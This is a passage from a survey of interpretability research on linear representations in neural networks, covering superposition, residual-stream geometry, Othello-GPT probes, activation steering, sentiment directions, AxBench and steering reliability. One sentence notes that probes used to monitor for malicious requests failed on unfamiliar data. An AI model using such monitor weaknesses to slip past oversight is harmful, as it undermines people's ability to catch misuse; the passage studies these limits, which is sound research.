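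Bau's rotation test had shown that single neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do, and Net2Vec had shown that fitted mixtures usually match them better still. Neither study explained why a network would mix its concepts. Superposition offers an explanation: the network may do so to fit more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. If so, no choice of axes can separate all the features, and researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons.

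Labelled examples are a poor tool for finding a network's features, because nobody has a complete list of what the network represents. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each represent a single feature, or to train networks that don't mix features. They compared the problem to learning disentangled representations, but noted that research in that area mostly looked for features already known.

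The 2018 article had made a limited attempt to group channels without labels. It arranged one picture's activations in a layer as a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated the table by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each resulting group combines a set of channels with the positions where they are active together. The groups apply only to that picture, so the method has to be repeated for each new one.

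Sparse autoencoders later produced directions that hold for many inputs. Lee and colleagues cite one study that found a direction for words beginning with "w" in a small language model, and another that found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A space with no privileged basis

Transformers gave researchers a further reason to stop treating neurons as the unit of analysis. The program's first framework for transformers came from Anthropic, the AI company where Olah was by then working. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, made up only of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They left out the MLP layers, which contain the neurons with a non-linear function, because they had made much less progress in understanding those layers.

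The parts of a transformer pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text. The stream starts as the embedding of the word or word fragment at that position. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then multiplies its output by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Transformers don't apply a non-linear function to the stream's individual coordinates, whereas ResNets, the image networks with the most similar design, apply one either on the stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

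As a result, the stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. For example, if the stream has two coordinates, a rotation of about 53 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding writes | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A layer adds | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| The stream is now | (3, 4) | (−1.4, 4.8) |
| A later layer reads with the weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
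| Value it reads | 10 | 10 |

Every coordinate has changed, but the later layer reads the same value, so its output is the same. In general, if one layer writes with a matrix W_O and another reads with W_I, rotating both replaces W_I W_O with (W_I Rᵀ)(R W_O), which is the same product because Rᵀ undoes R. A ReLU on the stream would break the equality, because it would leave (3, 4) unchanged but turn (−1.4, 4.8) into (0, 4.8). The later layer would then read 10.56 instead of 10.

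Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so no coordinate has a built-in meaning. They call the product W_I W_O the "virtual weights" between two layers, even if the layers are far apart. Since these weights don't depend on the choice of axes, one can trace a connection through the stream without interpreting its coordinates. They describe what the stream carries in terms of subspaces, because different layers can write to different subspaces without interfering with each other.

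A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect the stream to hold information in superposition and to be unusually hard to interpret.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" cites word-vector research on points other than features as directions. It cites Levy and Goldberg's work on factorising tables of word statistics when describing a transformer with no layers, which can only predict the next word from the current one. It also adapts Mikolov's term "skip-gram" to name a three-word pattern, the "skip-trigram". The transformer's residual stream still closely resembles a word-embedding space, since the individual axes have no special meaning in either.

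### Axes that training favours

The rotation argument shows that a transformer can work without special axes, but training may still produce them. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay along arbitrary directions, each would spread over many coordinates, and no coordinate should stand out.

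Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features lay along random directions, the coordinates would behave like draws from a normal distribution and their kurtosis should be 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

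The researchers then tested whether the model relied on these axes. They replaced its normalisation step, which treats coordinates slightly unequally, with one that doesn't depend on the axes. They then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream and the reverse rotation to every matrix that writes to it. The average loss in prediction quality was much smaller than the differences between training runs that start from different random weights. This confirms that the algebra holds in a real model, even with rounding errors.

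Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with fixed rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when every layer shared the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. The favoured axes therefore seem to come from training inside the layers. The main suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. The three researchers call this explanation provisional, and Caples and Neuhaus point out in a post on the same outliers that it was reached by elimination.

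A favoured axis need not correspond to a concept. These experiments explain why large values line up with coordinates, but not what the values represent. Large values also affect how directions are measured, because one very large coordinate can dominate a cosine. The vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995, although their second coordinates are opposite.

### The phrase "linear representation hypothesis"

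Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with popularising the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They summarise its claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Olah and Wattenberg both co-wrote the paper, and Wattenberg had earlier co-written the concept activation vector paper. This is the closest personal link between that work and the later program, though it doesn't show which ideas he brought with him.

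Lee and colleagues counted the papers on Google Scholar that use the phrase. They found three from before 2022, two from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025, for a total of 612 as of December 2025.

The 1976 paper was about how people mentally place numbers along an imaginary line, and the 2001 paper was about how animals order stimuli. The 2007 paper, on classifying farms from satellite images, used the related phrase "non-linear representation hypothesis". None of these first three papers was about features in neural networks, so at most two papers had used the phrase in its current sense by the end of 2022.

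The counts are consistent with *Toy Models of Superposition* having started the trend, but the sharpest rise came two years later. Park and colleagues had by then used the phrase in the title of their 2023 paper, which may have contributed. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out studies that examined linear structure without using the phrase, such as Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the idea was before 2022.

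### The strong and weak versions

The claim is ambiguous about how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some of them this way.

Several studies have found counterexamples to the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday lies next to Monday. A single direction can't capture this, because two days on opposite sides of that direction can have the same projection onto it. A defender could count the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as two separate linear features. Whether the circle refutes the strong version depends on what counts as a feature, and Olah himself has written that this is not a simple notion.

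Lee and colleagues object more to the weak version, which they think most researchers have in mind. No counterexample can refute it, because anyone can reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Taken literally, it is also easy to confirm, since a single linear feature is enough. Researchers who rely on it usually need a stronger claim, that the feature they are studying is linear in the model they are using. Evidence from other features or models doesn't establish that. Two studies of "gender", for example, may examine different things, such as the difference between "king" and "queen" and the stereotypes in a sentence about a nurse. A result for one model may also not hold for its successor.

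Researchers often use the hypothesis to justify their methods. Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that use it as a reason for choosing linear tools such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, and 11 that report examples supporting it. They accept that the findings of the first group remain valid observations about particular models. But without a comparison with non-linear methods, nobody can tell whether a linear tool was the right choice. There is also no accepted explanation for why networks would favour directions. Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks may favour information they can retrieve with little computation, but Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative.

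They propose to replace the general claim with one about a single feature in a particular model, at a particular location and on particular data. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average of ℓ(W a(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where a(x) is the activation for the input x, y(x) is the feature's true value, ℓ measures the error and ε is the largest average error allowed. The choice of feature can decide the result. Linear probes on a network trained on the game Othello did much better when they had to tell the player's own pieces from the opponent's than when they had to tell black from white.

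The definition makes the claim falsifiable, but it does not control for how well a probe can do on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech had an error of 2.8% on a trained network and 3.7% on an untrained one. If ε is 5%, both networks represent parts of speech linearly by this definition, and if it is 2%, neither does. To claim that a model uses the feature, Lee and colleagues also require that changing the representation change the model's output as a change in the feature would. An untrained network could hardly meet this condition, even if a probe predicts the feature accurately from its activations.

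## Supervised directions in transformer language models

Researchers studying transformers still trained classifiers on activations, subtracted the vectors of contrasting examples and added the difference back, as in the older methods. But their examples were whole texts instead of single words, and they mostly worked in the residual stream. Probing gives the clearest comparison with the older work, because two groups probed the same small transformer with different labels and reached opposite conclusions.

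### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on a tile, because later moves may have flipped it several times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It learns to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, each of which is one of 60 tiles, without any information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues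 trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening move. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of tiles, while linear probes on an untrained network were wrong on 27% to 29%. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of tiles when it used activations from the seventh layer, and on at least 25% when it used an untrained network. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

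The linear probes had learned little about colour. About 53% of the tiles in the data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 0.53 + 0.47 / 2 = 76.5% of tiles. The best linear probe was right on 79.6%.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the non-linear probe reported a different position, with one tile flipped. They took repeated steps

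x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x),

where the error measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α is the step size. Giulianelli and colleagues had changed an LSTM's state in much the same way. The change had to cover several layers in a row, since later layers also read information that an earlier change had left untouched. Othello-GPT then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

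### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Labels | Worst layer | Best layer |
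|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

A linear probe on an untrained network reached 34% to 37% accuracy in their experiments, far below the 71% to 73% that follows from Li and colleagues' error rates, so the two controls must have been set up differently. The gap between 75.0% and 99.6% doesn't depend on either control.

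The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1, so the points (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are black, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are white. No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, but m alone separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which would explain why the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues recovered the colours. They were right that the network represented the board, but wrong that the representation was non-linear.

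Nanda and colleagues find the relative labels sensible in hindsight because the rules treat the two players alike. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also give the example of an imagined neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, but someone looking for squared distance, which Newton's law of gravity uses, would call it linear.

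A linear probe may fail because the label was poorly chosen, but a researcher who is free to redefine the label until a probe succeeds can nearly always find something linear. Changing the activations along the probe's direction is a useful check because it tests whether later layers respond to the label as the researcher defined it.

Nanda and colleagues did this check by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer, without gradient descent. On 1,000 positions, they counted as errors the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them, with legality judged by the altered board.

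| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient steps with the non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A direction found from labels can also be a starting point for the kind of analysis that the circuits program favours. When a player plays on a tile, the first layer's attention heads write a vector for that move into the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues compared these vectors with the probe's "empty" directions and found an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 tiles, so the "empty" direction mostly encodes that nobody has played on the tile. Accuracy at telling empty tiles from occupied ones was 76.8% before the first attention heads and 98.9% after them.

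The network's representation of the board doesn't explain all of its play. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often found the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes could first recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few tiles are empty. Still, editing the board representation in 1,000 late positions changed the predictions as expected, and errors averaged 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an intervention.

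Smaller networks show again that a model may not use a representation that a probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a transformer with one layer and one attention head makes legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from its only layer about as accurately as from the first layer of deeper models, but the network did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

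The two Othello papers acknowledge some of the earlier work they build on. Li and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio for probing and follow Belinkov's advice to test probes by intervention. Nanda and colleagues credit the 2013 paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig with introducing the linear representation hypothesis, and thank Olah for pointing out what their result meant for that hypothesis. Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had also co-written the paper on concept activation vectors.

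### Adding the difference between two prompts

The word-analogy method subtracts one word's vector from another's and adds the result to a third. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did the same with activations inside a language model, which they call activation addition. They cite word2vec's arithmetic and the vectors that make generated faces smile as forerunners.

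The method needs two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads them to the same number of tokens, runs each through the model and records the residual stream at one chosen layer. Subtracting the second record from the first gives a vector for each token position. The researcher multiplies these vectors by a strength c and adds them at the same layer while the model processes a user's prompt, aligned with its beginning:

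h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋).

The remaining layers then run as usual. For the prompt "I hate you because", the unchanged GPT-2-XL wrote an insult, and the model with the love–hate vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Such examples make the method look better than it is, because Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of the first three completions for each vector.

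When a vector for weddings was added to GPT-2-XL's activations at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it. The vector also made the model better at predicting wedding-related sentences, and no worse at predicting others. On 29,774 factual questions, it barely changed how often the correct answer was among the model's top predictions. Vectors for other topics, except "art", raised the share of completions relevant to the topic by 5 to 20 percentage points when added at a strength of 2.

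The next table covers two practical tasks with two larger models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). In the first task, a classifier scores the toxicity of the model's text. In the second, the model must continue a film review with the opposite sentiment, and the score is the share of continuations that do so. Disfluency is higher when the text is less predictable under a separate language model.

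| Task | Model | Score, unsteered | Score, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 0.175 | 0.432 | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | 0.138 | 0.268 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Negative to positive | OPT | 0.445 | 0.564 | 9.38 | 20.95 |
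| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | 0.417 | 0.669 | 6.09 | 15.2 |

Steering changed sentiment much more than toxicity, and it made the text less fluent in every case. Prompting OPT to be less toxic raised its toxicity to 0.200, but OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so it is a poor model for comparing prompting with steering.

Turner and colleagues consider their results stronger evidence for linear features than a probe's accuracy, because they show that the model uses the information. They cite Alain and Bengio as having inferred from linear probes that language models' representations are partly linear, although Alain and Bengio's experiments were on image networks. Successfully steering a model by adding a vector doesn't show that the vector represents only one concept. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" also includes any other differences between the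 two prompts, just as the offset between two word vectors includes every difference between the words.

Mikolov and colleagues had reduced this problem by averaging the offsets of several pairs, and steering researchers soon did the same. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used successor, averages the differences over a whole dataset of contrasting prompts. Nguyen and Leng first scale each difference to length one, so that a few long ones can't dominate. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (1, 0) add up to (4, 4), which is at 45 degrees to the first axis. Scaled, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which add up to (1.6, 0.8), at about 27 degrees. Nguyen and Leng show that the sum of the scaled differences gives the most likely direction of the concept if those differences follow a standard distribution for directions, scattered evenly around the concept's direction.

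### Five ways to find sentiment

The 2017 sentiment neuron was a single coordinate of an LSTM's state. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for sentiment in transformers and found directions spread over many coordinates, as they expected in a residual stream without a privileged basis.

They wrote film reviews from a template with either two positive or two negative words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". From the activations at the adjectives, they computed a direction in five ways:

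- the difference between the average positive and average negative activation
- the weights of a linear probe
- the line between the centres of two clusters, found without labels
- the first principal component, also without labels
- a direction that they trained so that swapping the activation's component along it would reverse the model's answer (distributed alignment search)

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, these directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. The closest match, at 0.991, was between the mean difference and the probe's weights. These two can point in very different directions when the noise in different neurons is correlated, but they may have matched here because there were few examples. If training starts with all weights at zero and the two groups are equally large, the first step of gradient descent is proportional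 to the mean difference. With only a few dozen adjectives in hundreds of dimensions, the probe may never need to move far from that direction.

To test the directions outside the template, Tigges and colleagues took words from web text with the most extreme readings and had GPT-4 label them as positive, neutral or negative. They then tested whether the model uses the directions. For two texts with opposite sentiment and activations a and b, they replaced a with

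a + [(b − a) · u] u,

where u is the direction. This gives a the same reading along u as b and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. They counted how often the model's answer reversed, first on template reviews and then on 460 pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. All values are percentages.

| Direction | Labels of extreme words match, GPT-2 small | Answers reversed, template reviews, Pythia-1.4B | Answers reversed, real reviews, Pythia-1.4B |
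|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 80 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 89 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Cluster centres | 78 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 81 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Distributed alignment search | 86 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Random | – | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The directions generalised from a handful of adjectives to real reviews, but mostly weakly. The direction trained for the swap reversed three times as many answers as any other, although all five were similar in GPT-2 small. Emneby and colleagues found the same order with birth years, where a direction trained for the replacement worked best. The percentages also somewhat overstate the effect, because each is the result for the best layer, and the real reviews include only those the model had classified correctly. Swapping worked best on real reviews in the middle layers, whereas Tigges and colleagues would have expected the first or last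 layer to do best if sentiment were simply a property of each word's embedding.

An erasure experiment gave clearer evidence that the model relies on the direction. In Pythia-2.8B, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every layer and every token of reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Deleting the LSTM's sentiment neuron had barely reduced a probe's accuracy, but those researchers retrained the probe after the deletion, so it could use other neurons. Tigges and colleagues did not retrain the later layers, so those layers could not adjust to the loss of the direction.

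Much of the sentiment information was stored at commas. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have stored the sentiment of the preceding phrase there for later use. In a separate test on short stories about people who love or hate parties, swapping only the activations at two commas had about as much effect as swapping those at the phrases before them. Word embeddings cannot store sentiment this way, because the vector for a comma is the same in every text.

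Tigges and colleagues don't claim that their sentiment direction is the only one. It may be the main component of several more specific directions. It is also unclear from the data whether the model has one two-sided direction or separate directions for positive and negative words. If x is the direction for "emotionally charged" and y the direction for sentiment, then x + y is a direction for positive words and x − y is one for negative words, and this pair spans the same plane as x and y.

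### Hundreds of concepts in one benchmark

Othello tiles and film sentiment are single cases that researchers chose because a direction seemed likely to work. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a large scale, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 model. The concepts come from feature descriptions in Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for these models.

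The supervised methods learned a direction for each concept from 72 texts that a language model wrote to express it and 72 ordinary responses without it. The mean difference and the linear probe treat every token in a text that expresses the concept as an example of it. This makes the labels noisy, because even the word "the" in a text about bridges counts as an example of the bridge concept.

The benchmark scores detection and steering separately. For detection, each method scores every token of a new text along its direction, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. Some negative examples are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept is river banks. For steering, the method changes the model's activations while the model answers ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer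 from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 gives an overall score of 0. A strong vector that makes the model repeat the concept endlessly therefore scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half.

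Methods that read a direction, including the mean difference, were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. The mean difference beat the sparse autoencoders on both tests, so a direction learned from 144 labelled texts was more useful than a feature found without labels. This is surprising because the concepts came from the autoencoders' own feature descriptions. But other programs generated those descriptions automatically, and if a description is wrong, the benchmark scores the feature on a concept that it doesn't represent.

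Only one method that changed activations, Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1, came close to prompting and finetuning. It trains a single vector w for both detecting a concept and steering the model. The reading at each token is the activation's projection onto w, with negative values set to zero. To steer, the method adds w to every token's activation in proportion to the average of the highest readings. Haufe's analysis implies that the best vector for reading generally differs from the best one for adding, so using one vector for both is a compromise. Training w on the model's output as well as on the labels apparently makes it a good compromise.

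These detection scores matter to researchers who want to monitor a model with probes, but they may overstate performance on other data. The training and test texts in AxBench are synthetic and come from the same procedure. In *False Sense of Security*, probes for malicious requests did very well on texts like their training examples but failed on other collections.

### Labels for features found without them

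In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They describe an autoencoder as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, and find the labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".

They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active, and predicted a tag when this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pairing of a feature with a tag by a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that are predicted). A feature for sport in general would have perfect recall for a baseball tag, but if only a tenth of its predicted posts were about baseball, its F1 score would be 2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1) = 0.18. A feature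 for a single team would have high precision but low recall. They also discarded features unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairings.

To steer, they set a feature's value z to a fixed number α and rebuilt the activation from the autoencoder, adding back whatever it had failed to reconstruct. The result simplifies to

x′ = x + (α − z) d,

where d is the feature's direction in the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations. Steering with an autoencoder is thus also vector addition, with a strength that depends on the input. Jørgensen and Hansen take the direction from the decoder, not from the encoder that reads the feature, and cite Haufe and colleagues for the reason. The neuroimaging paper's distinction between reading weights and patterns has thus entered work on language models.

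Steering with features chosen this way came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but not to its result for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because Gemma was trained to follow instructions. They tuned their procedure on seven of the eleven sites and on one layer, and held out another layer to check that the method carried over.

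The comparison with AxBench is still uneven. They steered with the features that best matched their labels, while AxBench sampled concepts from the published list whether or not the features were good. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench had used one for all. The result supports the narrower claim that an unsupervised autoencoder can contain good steering directions, and that labelled examples help researchers find these directions rather than compute new ones.

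### Vectors that fail on some inputs

A steering vector with a positive average effect may do nothing on some inputs and push the model the wrong way on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied contrastive activation addition in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work on these datasets had found that steering worked well for some behaviours and not for others.

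Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the matching and non-matching examples pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, which doesn't show how much they vary. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the same mean as (1, 2) and (1, −2), so both datasets give the steering vector (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that vector in the first dataset but only 0.45 in the second, where the vector leaves out most of what distinguishes each pair.

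This measure is similar to the offset concentration that Fournier and colleagues used for word pairs, and their warning about comparing a difference with a mean that includes it applies here too. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Researchers could compute both quantities from the training examples to predict which vectors are likely to fail.

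Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on how the model represents the behaviour than on how the examples are worded. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly found that concept activation vectors made from two photograph collections were nearly perpendicular, although both detected the same concept.

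Braun concludes that steering fails when the model's representation of a behaviour is not linear enough for one direction to approximate it. The evidence fits this explanation, but noise in the activations would produce the same low agreement, and so would a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction.

### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues reported circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year. According to Lee and colleagues, both occur in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

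Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. The readings along the direction that points to Monday are as follows.

| Days | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A linear probe for "Monday" with a threshold of 0.8 would be perfect, and so would a similar probe for each of the other days. A researcher would have to compare the seven directions with one another to notice that the days form a circle, because the probes' success alone would not reveal it.

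Offsets do much worse than probes. The step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and of −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, which points almost the opposite way. The seven steps lead once around the circle and add up to zero, so averaging them to get a "next day" vector, as one averages word pairs or prompt pairs, gives zero. A matrix that rotates the plane by 51 degrees takes every day to the next, so the matrix-plus-constant approximation that Merullo and colleagues used for factual relations could represent "the day after" on such a circle, while a single offset could not.
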